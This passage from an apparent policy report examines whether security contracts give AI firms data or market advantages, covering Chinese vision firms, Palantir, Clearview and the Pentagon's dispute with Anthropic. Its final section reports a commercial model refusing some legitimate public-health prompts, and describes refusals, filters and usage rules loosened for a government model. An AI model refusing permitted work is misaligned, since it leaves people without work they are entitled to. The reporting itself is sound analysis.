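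| CloudWalk | 2020 | Shanghai, 2022 | 2024: revenue 0.4 billion, loss over 0.5 billion |
| Hikvision | 2019 | Shenzhen, 2010 | 2024: revenue 92.5 billion, profit 12.0 billion |

The figures for Megvii and Yitu are old because neither firm went public. Their losses also include large accounting charges on investors' preference shares, so the underlying businesses were healthier than the table suggests. CloudWalk's decline is harder to attribute to accounting, since its 2024 revenue was less than half its 2021 revenue.

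Hikvision is the only one of the five with large and steady profits. It was already the world's biggest maker of video surveillance equipment in the early 2010s, before the police AI boom, so data from AI contracts can't have given it that lead. Years of selling cameras to the state surely helped it grow, but in 2024 the division that serves Chinese public bodies, including the police, brought in only about 15% of its revenue.

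SenseTime has the best claim to have turned security work into a lasting lead. In May 2026 it announced that the research firm IDC had ranked it first by share of China's computer-vision market in 2025, for the tenth year running (SenseTime, 2026). That market includes government customers, however, so the ranking doesn't show which firm sells the most to commercial customers. Computer vision is also now a small part of SenseTime's business. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that computer vision brought in 497 million yuan, or 17% of revenue, while generative AI brought in 80%.

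SenseTime's total revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023. The company then reported a recovery to 3.8 billion in 2024 and 5.0 billion in 2025. Generative AI revenue grew by 51% in 2025 and computer vision revenue by 3.4%, according to KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*. Computer vision revenue growth then rose to 13.9% in the first half of 2026.

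Police video probably has little to do with SenseTime's new growth. The company's generative AI category includes renting out computing capacity as well as selling its own models. In July 2026 its data centres processed more than 2.4 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, and its customers included four other model developers. SenseTime's skill in vision may have carried over, however. It is building models that handle images and text together, which it describes as an extension of its long work on vision.

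SenseTime made its first profit since listing in the first half of 2026, but the 617 million yuan is a weak sign of commercial success. The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* attributes the profit partly to gains in the value of AI companies in which SenseTime had invested. On the company's adjusted measure, which excludes such gains, it lost 386 million yuan.

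Sanctions, rather than any weakness in the data advantage, may have held these firms back by making advanced chips and foreign capital harder to get. The United States imposed the sanctions because of the firms' security work, so they are part of that work's overall effect on the firms. A manager deciding whether to bid for a police contract should therefore take sanctions into account, although a study of whether police data improves products should exclude their effects.

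### Early research and state money

The start-ups' early success also has explanations that don't involve police data. SenseTime grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In 2014, before the company existed, the laboratory's researchers reached 99.15% accuracy on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, which was better than people had managed. They had trained their system on about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The result shows that the founders were among the best in the world at face recognition before they had police customers. However, the test used fairly clear photographs, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would have handled blurred street video, where police data might matter more.

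Government investment is a more general alternative explanation for these firms' commercial success. Chinese national and local governments run venture capital funds, and a state-owned fund led Megvii's $460 million funding round in 2017. That year, the city of Guangzhou reportedly gave CloudWalk, which is based there, about 2 billion yuan in support. When SenseTime went public days after the Treasury's ban, state-backed funds were among the investors that had committed in advance to buy its shares.

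Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared the investments of government and private funds in China. They found that:

- government funds spread their money more widely across the country
- they chose firms with weaker records, but these firms then grew faster than the ones private funds chose
- private funds tended to follow government funds into the same firms, especially when a firm with a weak record had backing from its home government.

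These findings make the histories harder to interpret. A firm with state backing can hire more engineers and attract private investors, so it might release more software even if its police contracts brought no useful data. A local government may also be both investor and customer. If it buys shares in a firm in March and face recognition from it in June, the firm's growth over the next year could come from the money, the data or the signal that the state would not let it fail.

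The study of data-rich contracts controlled for firms' earlier funding, but its results would still be biased if firms with such contracts received more state investment afterwards. The finding about faster growth also doesn't prove that state money caused the growth, because officials may know which local firms are promising before those firms have a track record. Both explanations could be partly right, and matching the contract records to the venture capital records would help to separate them.

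### Who makes China's leading language models?

The best-known Chinese language models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax, not from the face-recognition firms. One might expect otherwise if police data had given those firms a general lead in AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all started after 2020, so they had little or no time to win the police contracts that the Chinese studies examine. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University, started only in 2019.

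Alibaba is the clearest exception. From 2016 it worked with the city of Hangzhou on City Brain, a system that analysed traffic camera footage to help the traffic police. But Alibaba already had enormous amounts of commercial data and a large cloud business, and traffic video is of little use for teaching a model to write code. Alibaba also invested early in Megvii and SenseTime, so it may have learned something from their work with the state.

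High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, initially funded DeepSeek. Chinese military bodies have since sought systems that use DeepSeek's models, as Reuters reported in October 2025, but this demand followed the models' success. Anyone can download the models, so an army can run them on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

Chinese state investors have continued to fund AI firms where police contracts played no obvious part. In March 2025, for example, Zhipu raised money from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. This fits the view that state capital matters to Chinese AI firms whether or not they work for the police.

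The older firms may have helped the newer ones by training their future staff. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, was a vice-president at SenseTime. If working on large vision systems there taught him and his colleagues how to build models, part of the benefit of SenseTime's government business went to a competitor and would not show up in a count of SenseTime's own products.

### Palantir's move into business software

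Palantir is the strongest case of a security supplier that succeeded commercially. It began in 2003 by building counterterrorism software for American intelligence agencies, and later sold to companies that often had "fundamentally similar challenges in working with data", according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). A bank looking for fraud, for example, has to connect names, payments and addresses held in different databases, much as an analyst tracing a terrorist network does.

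The table shows how Palantir's revenue has split between government and commercial customers. The 2019 figures come from NZ Herald coverage of its listing documents, the 2025 figures from its annual report, and the 2026 figures from 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of its latest results.

| Period | Government revenue | Commercial revenue | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|---|
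| 2019 | $346 million | $397 million | 53% |
| 2025 | about $2.4 billion | about $2.1 billion | 46% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.15 billion | $1.17 billion | 50.5% |

In that quarter, Palantir's US commercial revenue passed its US government revenue for the first time, at $984 million against $953 million (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). The company's shift towards commercial customers has not been steady. Worldwide, businesses already accounted for more than half of its revenue in 2019, but government revenue then grew about sevenfold by 2025, while commercial revenue grew about fivefold. Commercial revenue has only recently grown faster again, by 113% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 81% for government revenue.

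Some of Palantir's earlier commercial revenue was also less impressive than it looked, because it came from young companies that bought Palantir's software after Palantir had invested in them. Its annual report acknowledges that some of these companies went bankrupt or ended their contracts.

Most obviously, Palantir carried over software from its government work. Intelligence agencies need to control exactly who can see each record and to log every search, and banks and hospitals have similar needs. Palantir also sends its engineers to work alongside customers, and says it finds ideas for new features and products this way. An engineer who learns at an army base how to keep software running without an internet connection can use the same methods on an oil rig. These gains come from software and know-how that can be shared across customers, rather than from government data.

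Palantir denies that it reuses customers' data. It says in its annual report that it is "not in the business of collecting, mining, or selling data". In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) added that each customer's copy of its software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct". Palantir was responding to the concern that it was helping US agencies pool their records on citizens, but the same separation would keep an army's files out of a bank's system.

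Outsiders can't check this fully. Still, Palantir would have less use for the data than a face-recognition firm, because, as The Information noted, it builds no language models of its own. Its software connects customers' data to other companies' models. It spent only $22 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, far too little to own the data centres needed to train a leading model, although it could in principle rent them.

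The timing suggests that other companies' language models did much to bring about Palantir's commercial boom. In the second quarter of 2023, twenty years after its founding, Palantir's revenue was growing by only 13% a year. That year it introduced its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets customers use language models with their own data, and growth then accelerated every quarter for three years. Two decades of intelligence work may well have prepared the company to sell such a product, since its customers' data was already organised and access to it controlled, but without the models it would have had much less to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that losing access to Anthropic's Claude would force Palantir to rebuild parts of its platform mid-contract.

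Palantir's fast growth does not prove that it dominates a market. The company considers its main competition to be customers' attempts to build their own software, and nobody publishes a market share for such in-house software.

### Clearview AI and data that went to the police

Clearview AI, an American company, supplied data to police rather than getting it from them. It copied pictures of faces from social media and other websites, and sold police the ability to search them. By early 2025 it had 60 billion images, or about seven for every person alive, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. Few face-recognition firms probably had more data, yet Clearview's recurring revenue was only $16 million a year and it had not made a profit.

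The law explains much of this. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview in Illinois, where companies generally need people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bans Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also denied access to police and other agencies in Illinois for five years from the court's order, which a judge signed in May 2022, according to the ACLU. Federal agencies and those in other states could continue to buy access.

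The settlement required Clearview to delete the face scans it made before it stopped selling to private customers, but Clearview could make them again from the same pictures while working as a government contractor, because Illinois law exempts such contractors. Its police customers therefore gave it a legal basis for holding data that it would otherwise have needed consent to collect. The ban on sales to private customers also covers only the database, so Clearview could still sell its matching algorithm to a bank or an airline that supplied its own photographs. Everalbum, by contrast, had to delete its algorithms as well as the pictures.

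Legal costs have continued to strain Clearview. Under a separate class-action settlement that a federal judge approved in March 2025, people whose faces were in the database received a 23% stake in the company, which Biometric Update valued at $51.75 million. Their lawyer had said that Clearview didn't have enough cash to pay them fairly (Fortune, 2024). In October 2026, Clearview was still fighting a fine from Britain's privacy regulator and argued that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

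Clearview AI's government contracts are modest. BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* lists one of about $10 million with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2025 and one of $225,000 with Customs and Border Protection in 2026. Clearview's small revenue shows that a firm can have a huge amount of data and still be unable to sell much. The data may still have been valuable commercially, since Clearview might have earned much more from shops and landlords if the law had let it.

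### What military contracts are worth to frontier AI companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already among the world's leading AI developers when they and xAI signed their Pentagon contracts in July 2025. The office that awarded the contracts, CDAO (2025), called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it wanted to use technology that companies had already built for other customers. The contracts therefore can't explain how those three companies became leaders, though they could help them stay ahead.

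The money is too small to do much of that. Each contract's $200 million ceiling covers two years, according to Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. Spread evenly over eight quarters, that is at most

$200 million / 8 = $25 million a quarter.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The ceiling would be

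$25 million / $17,000 million ≈ 0.15%

of that. A ceiling is also a limit rather than a promise, and the government can spend less. Anthropic probably received much less than its share, since the government turned against it in early 2026 over its limits on military use.

The comparison depends heavily on the date and the company. In the third quarter of 2025, just after the awards, $25 million would have been 1.8% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue and about 0.02% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Bloomberg reported that xAI's revenue that quarter was $107 million, so the contract could have increased it by up to about 23%. The same award may therefore matter much more to a young company with few customers than to a larger rival.

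The Pentagon's work with these companies grew in 2026, but even a contract worth $2 billion over two years, ten times the original ceiling, would bring in $250 million a quarter, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue. Palantir, whose software government agencies depend on, received $953 million from the US government in the third quarter of 2026. The same amount would have been 5.6% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. That is enough to be worth pursuing, but businesses and individual users would still account for nearly all of Anthropic's growth.

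A military contract's share of revenue doesn't measure the reputation and information the contract can bring, or what the company could lose in a dispute. If the government bars its contractors from using a model, the developer may lose sales through firms such as Palantir as well as its own contract. A company might therefore care far more about its relations with the Pentagon than a contract worth 0.15% of its revenue would suggest.

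### The firms nobody has heard of

These companies appear here because they are well known, so they are a poor sample. The five Chinese firms make up less than 0.5% of the 1,095 face-recognition firms in the Chinese data that had a government contract. Some of the others may have used police data to build a profitable business, such as access control for office buildings, without press coverage. Others may have won one contract and closed. Looking only at famous firms could make the effect seem larger or smaller than it is.

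The cases are more useful as evidence against sweeping claims. CloudWalk had police customers, state support and a stock-market listing, but its revenue still collapsed, so a security contract is not enough to secure a commercial lead. Palantir's history is hard to reconcile with the idea that government work leaves a firm unfit to serve private customers. DeepSeek's rise shows that a Chinese firm could become a leading AI developer without years of police contracts.

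None of this contradicts the estimated gain from data-rich contracts. SenseTime or CloudWalk could have released additional products and lost money on them, or lost customers later when generative AI drew spending elsewhere. One firm's history can't show how it would have fared without its police work. To find out, researchers would have to follow the whole sample up to 2026 and compare the survival and commercial revenue of firms whose first contracts were rich in data with those of firms whose first contracts were not. The United States sanctioned only a few of these firms, so most of the sample would be free of the complication that makes the famous cases hard to interpret.

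## Do security contracts concentrate the AI market?

Nobody has measured whether security contracts leave the AI market with fewer or larger firms. The Chinese studies counted products, not market shares, and what happened to a few famous companies reveals little about their rivals. Economists can explain how contracts might concentrate a market, and there is some evidence on each step. This evidence suggests that security approvals and the cost of changing suppliers usually do more to keep competitors out than exclusive data does.

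### The feedback loop

Data could concentrate the market through a feedback loop:

1. A firm wins a police contract and receives street video that its rivals can't see.
2. It trains on the video, and its face recognition makes fewer mistakes.
3. The better product helps it win the next contract, and it sells the same algorithm to shops.
4. The new contract brings more video, and the firm trains again.

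Data from security contracts can keep reinforcing a firm's lead only if the firm is allowed to train on it, and US rules now forbid that by default in many federal contracts. The data must also be exclusive, rivals must have no good substitute, and extra data must keep improving the product.

In China the data is only partly exclusive. Beraja and colleagues observed that each local government collects its own video and hires particular firms to analyse it, so other firms cannot get that video. But China has hundreds of local police forces, and a firm that loses a contract in Harbin may get similar video in Daqing. A single national buyer that gave all its video to one firm would create a much stronger advantage.

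As evidence that firms lack a substitute for government data, Beraja and colleagues quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, who said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. That figure covers data of every kind, so it doesn't show whether a face-recognition firm could have collected enough video itself.

Invented numbers can show what happens when the benefit of extra data fades. Suppose that a system's error rate is

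error = 8% × n^(−0.3)

where n is the amount of training video, counted in contracts. Because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, ten times the data halves the error.

| Contracts' worth of video | Error rate (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 11 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2.0% |

An established firm with video from ten contracts would have an error rate of 4.0%, and a newcomer with video from one would have 8.0%. If each won ten more contracts, their rates would fall to 3.3% and 3.9%, closing most of the gap. If only the established firm won ten more, the gap would grow. So diminishing returns let a newcomer catch up only if it keeps getting data. They also make each new contract's data more valuable to the newcomer, whose second contract would cut its error rate by 1.5 points, about twice what the established firm would gain from ten more.

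Market concentration depends heavily on how the police choose a supplier. A department that always buys the system with the fewest errors will pick the established firm even if its error rate is only half a percentage point lower. The loop of contracts and data can then continue long after extra data has stopped making much practical difference. A shop that accepts a 4% error rate will probably choose by price instead.

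### Does data protect a market leader?

How quickly returns fade is also central to recent theory. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, model two identical firms that use machines such as robots. The machines generate data, which makes the next period's machines more productive. If the firms start with K₁ and K₂ machines and pool their data, each learns from

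N = K₁ + K₂

but without pooling, each learns only from its own machines. When prices are fixed, pooling raises the firms' combined profits. When the firms compete for the same customers, pooling increases the output of both and pushes down the price, so each may prefer to keep its data to itself. A firm has most to lose by sharing if extra data would still improve the product a lot, and little to lose if the improvement levels off early.

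More data doesn't guarantee more customers. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) simulated competition between prediction models and found that a firm that invested in better data sometimes had a smaller market share than if it had kept the same data as its rivals. The result depended on how many firms competed and which moved first.

Web search provides some of the best real-market measurements of how much more data helps a firm. Google has about 90% of the market worldwide and far more data than Microsoft's Bing. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's records to estimate how its results improved as it handled more searches. They predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a standard measure of relevance, only from 23.5% to 24.8%. Forcing Google to share its data would therefore barely change market shares.

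Habit and unfamiliarity mattered more. The researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. When those users then had to choose without payment, a third stayed with Bing. The researchers calculate that Bing's share of the US desktop market would rise from 11% to 24% if switching took no effort, everyone thought about the choice and nobody misjudged Bing's quality.

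Allcott and colleagues call their estimate of the value of data speculative because it requires strong assumptions. Face recognition could also differ from search. Bing already handles a great many searches, so more data would probably improve it only a little, whereas a new face-recognition firm may have almost no street video. A police department can also test two systems side by side, which few people do with search engines.

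### Approvals and track records

To sell AI for classified work in the United States, a firm and its staff need security clearances, however good its model is. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the firm for its clearance. The software must also run on an accredited network, and a small developer will often have to rent space on one from a cloud company that also sells AI, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

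Approval can take longer than developing a new model. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

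Agencies also consider how well bidders performed on earlier contracts. Under US law, they may not mark a firm down for having no record, but a rival with a good record can still score higher.

Once a firm has security approval for one government contract, it can win the next more easily, even if it never keeps any data. A large company can spread the cost of approval over many contracts, while a start-up has to pay before it earns anything. But approvals directly protect firms from competition only in government work. They would concentrate the commercial market only if the money or reputation from government work mattered there, and for the largest AI developers the money is tiny.

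### How hard was it to replace Claude?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a rare test of vendor lock-in because the customer was determined to leave. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported an official's concession that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses. A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official who predicted that disentangling the military from Claude would be an "enormous pain".

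In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out. Air Force Times described several obstacles:

- Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool.
- Developers would lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data.
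- Some staff went back to doing Claude's tasks by hand in Excel.
- Others delayed the change, partly because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle.

These obstacles came mostly from the work customers had done around Claude and from the certification rules. None came from government data that Anthropic had and its rivals lacked.

The change went faster than some of the warnings suggested. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting later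 that month, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, after missing its end-of-August target, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), which cites the BBC.

Leaving therefore took about seven months, even for a customer that could order its staff to switch. A buyer who had only found a slightly cheaper model would probably have stayed. Michael also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the preference he described resembles the result of the search experiment, in which many people were happy to stay with the rival after trying it.

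Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military's dependence on private companies extends well beyond one model. They wrote in late October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude, but the reports they link to for this are from March. Their better evidence is Maven, which Palantir owns and licenses to the US military and its allies, although taxpayers paid for its development. The platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Replacing Claude meant connecting another model to Maven, whereas replacing Palantir would probably mean moving the data and rebuilding the tools that use it.

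Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest stage in a long shift of military technology to private firms. Officials expected commercial competition to make weapons cheaper and better, but after the Cold War the defence industry consolidated into a handful of companies and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run and oversee military data systems, and to accept that this will be expensive and inefficient at first. Their history is a good warning that a competitive market may not stay competitive. It also shows that a supplier can be replaced. Palantir took over Google's work on Project Maven, from which the platform came, after Google withdrew in 2018, but that was early in the project, when there was much less to move to a new supplier.

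### Contracts that bring in competitors

A government can also use contracts to increase competition. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired four rival developers at once, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks for secret and more sensitive data.

| Company | Main role in AI |
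|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok models, through xAI |
| OpenAI | The models behind ChatGPT |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud computing |
| NVIDIA | Chips, and some models of its own |
| Reflection | Models that customers can download |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, and some models of its own |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing, and some models of its own |
| Oracle | Cloud computing |

SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, as the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office explains. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, and Reflection is a newer start-up backed by NVIDIA, according to Breaking Defense.

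The Pentagon says in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it wants to prevent "AI vendor lock". Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the best model may change every month. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, which already had Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

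The portal could itself create lock-in. According to the War Department, more than 1.3 million people used it within five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. If those agents work only with one company's model, changing models will be expensive again. However, it is unclear how elaborate the agents are, since one official told Vincent in September of being unable to build any there.

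The list of eight companies also overstates the competition. Several of them mainly supply computing power, and some own stakes in others, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Reflection is the only newcomer. The list doesn't show how the work is divided, either. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Eight equal suppliers would score 8 × 12.5² = 1,250. If one supplier had 80% of the work and the other seven split the rest equally, the score would be about 6,460. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so spending by company matters far more than the number of agreements.

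Competition that depends on one buyer is also fragile. The Pentagon wants several suppliers, but it removed one of the strongest within months. Contracts can help new firms more when the buyer asks for new ideas, as the Air Force did in its Open competitions, but those awards came with no exclusive data.

### When would sharing government data be worth it?

Giving firms government data might benefit society even if it concentrated the market somewhat, as long as it raised growth enough. The 2021 working paper by Beraja and colleagues includes a model of this trade-off, but the abstract of a later version does not mention it.

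Firms in the model can develop government software, commercial software or products that need no data. The state buys surveillance software, and surveillance produces data. A firm can get this data only by winning a contract, but may then use it for commercial software too. The quality of a commercial product is

q_c = [α·d_g^((γ−1)/γ) + (1−α)·d_p^((γ−1)/γ)]^(βγ/(γ−1)) × x_c^(1−β)

As before, d_g and d_p are government and private data, while x_c is everything else the firm uses. The number α measures how useful government data is compared with private data, γ measures how easily one can replace the other, and β measures how much data matters compared with other inputs.

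More spending on surveillance raises growth in this model. It increases both the price of government software and the supply of data, which makes software more profitable and leads firms to invest more in research. The spending also distorts innovation if buyers are fairly willing to replace other products with software, because inventors then move into software that needs data and away from everything else.

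Faster growth can still leave people worse off. Some resources go into surveillance and research instead of consumption, and people may dislike the state collecting and sharing their data. With this privacy cost, the welfare of a typical household is

U = 1/(ρ − (1−θ)g) × (C/Y − φ·D_g/Y)^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

where g is the growth rate, C/Y is the share of private output that people consume, and D_g/Y is the amount of government data relative to output. The number φ measures how much people dislike the collection and sharing of their data. The other two describe the household's preferences: ρ is its impatience, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as it gets richer. More government data raises g, but it can lower C/Y and it increases the privacy cost.

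Beraja and colleagues chose α = 0.8 to match their finding that commercial software rose by about two thirds as much as government software. At that value and without privacy costs, the best policy devotes about 8% of all spending in the model to surveillance software. If α is below 0.7, the state should provide no data. With a privacy cost of φ = 0.1, it should provide none even when α is 0.8. Beraja and colleagues conclude that providing data may be justified when firms can reuse it well and people have limited privacy concerns.

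In the model, a state could also spend too much. Growth is fastest at the highest level of spending tested, one third of the total, but welfare there is about 40% below its peak, even assuming surveillance itself does people no harm.

The exact numbers are of little use for policy. No government devotes close to 8% of its economy to surveillance software, and Beraja and colleagues call the exercise speculative because several important values are unknown. The model also can't show a firm coming to dominate a market, because new firms in it can enter freely and make commercial software from private data alone. A firm that used police data to drive out its rivals and then raised prices would do further harm.

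### What would each remedy change?

Opening government data to all qualified firms would end contractors' exclusive access and, in the model by Beraja and colleagues, increase innovation further. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* reports that one of them, David Yang, suggested treating access to government data as public infrastructure, like roads or bridges, while keeping basic privacy protections. Newcomers would benefit most if additional data brings diminishing returns, as in the example of the two face-recognition firms. But sharing may do little where customers stay with a supplier out of habit, as they do in web search.

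Tong and Manea think blanket data-sharing requirements are misplaced, because the value of sharing among competitors depends on how long extra data keeps improving the product and how strongly demand responds to price. But their model covers data that firms generate themselves, while the police collect street video. Privacy is a more obvious problem with street video, because every additional firm that receives it could leak or misuse it.

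Secure access would reduce that risk. Firms would send their software to a government computer, which would train or test it on the video without releasing the video. The effect on competition depends on what the firms can take away. If they can take the trained model, they can all use it in commercial products, although the model may reveal some personal information. If they can take only a test score, nobody gains a training advantage, but a newcomer can show that its system works. The US standards agency NIST already tests face recognition on government photographs that developers never see. A good score on this test could partly make up for a short record of government contracts.

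Portability terms would make it cheaper to change suppliers by requiring the current one to hand over prompts, records and agents in a form that other companies' models can use. For a platform like Maven, the terms would also have to cover the data and its connections to the tools. M-25-22, the White House memorandum on buying AI, already encourages federal agencies to ask for portability, but it exempts the classified systems from which the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude. Portability also wouldn't shorten the time needed to certify a replacement model. An agency could avoid that delay by certifying two models from the start, though it would have to pay for both.

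Deleting models that a firm trained on data it had no permission to use would take away an advantage the firm should never have had, as the Everalbum settlement was meant to do. Deletion would not affect firms that trained with an agency's consent, and it would not bring back customers that rivals had already lost. Investigators would have to prove what data the firm used, which is difficult. Deletion also does more damage when more people rely on the model, so a government might be reluctant to order it if its own armed forces use the model.

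## Do security clients change the rules that AI models follow?

Security agencies have got AI companies to loosen the rules for the models they sell to governments, but there is much less evidence that this has changed the models everyone else uses. The court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows in unusual detail how the two bargained over what a model may do.

### Contract, company policy and training

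Suppose an intelligence officer asks a language model to use phone location data to list everyone who attended a protest. Three kinds of rule could affect what happens:

- The contract sets out what the agency may use the model for. If it permits all lawful uses, the officer may make the request unless a law forbids it.
- The company's usage policy may forbid tracking protesters. Such a ban is called a use restriction, and it binds the agency only if the agency has agreed to it.
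- The company may have trained the model to decline requests like this one, which is called a refusal. The model may then refuse even though the contract allows the request.

Many companies also add filters, which are separate programs that look for harmful requests and can block them.

These rules don't always match. A model may help with something the policy forbids because it can't detect that the people on the list were protesting. It may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for public health.

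The Pentagon mostly used Claude Gov, a government-specific model, from March 2025. The table compares it with the commercial version.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions | Refuses less when handling classified material |
| Filters | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
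| Usage policy | The full list of restrictions | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection by January 2026 |

Anthropic mentioned the lower rate of refusals when it announced Claude Gov in June 2025. The rest comes from the main ruling in the dispute, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

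Even the looser policy always banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But both bans were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the bans technically. When Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

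### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and won its Pentagon contract in July 2025. The two bans applied throughout, and the Pentagon raised no security objection to them.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two bans. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

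Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He opposed mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and partly because the law had not caught up with AI. For example, American agencies can buy some location records from data brokers, but no agency had enough analysts to read millions of them. A model can do this cheaply, which removes a practical limit on surveillance without any change in the law.

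On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The argument became public that month, when Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began reporting on the talks.

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that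 Claude was essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

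The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day later he emailed Anthropic about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

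Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would have been at least twenty times as large. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, but more than a hundred business customers had told it they were worried about the government's actions.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

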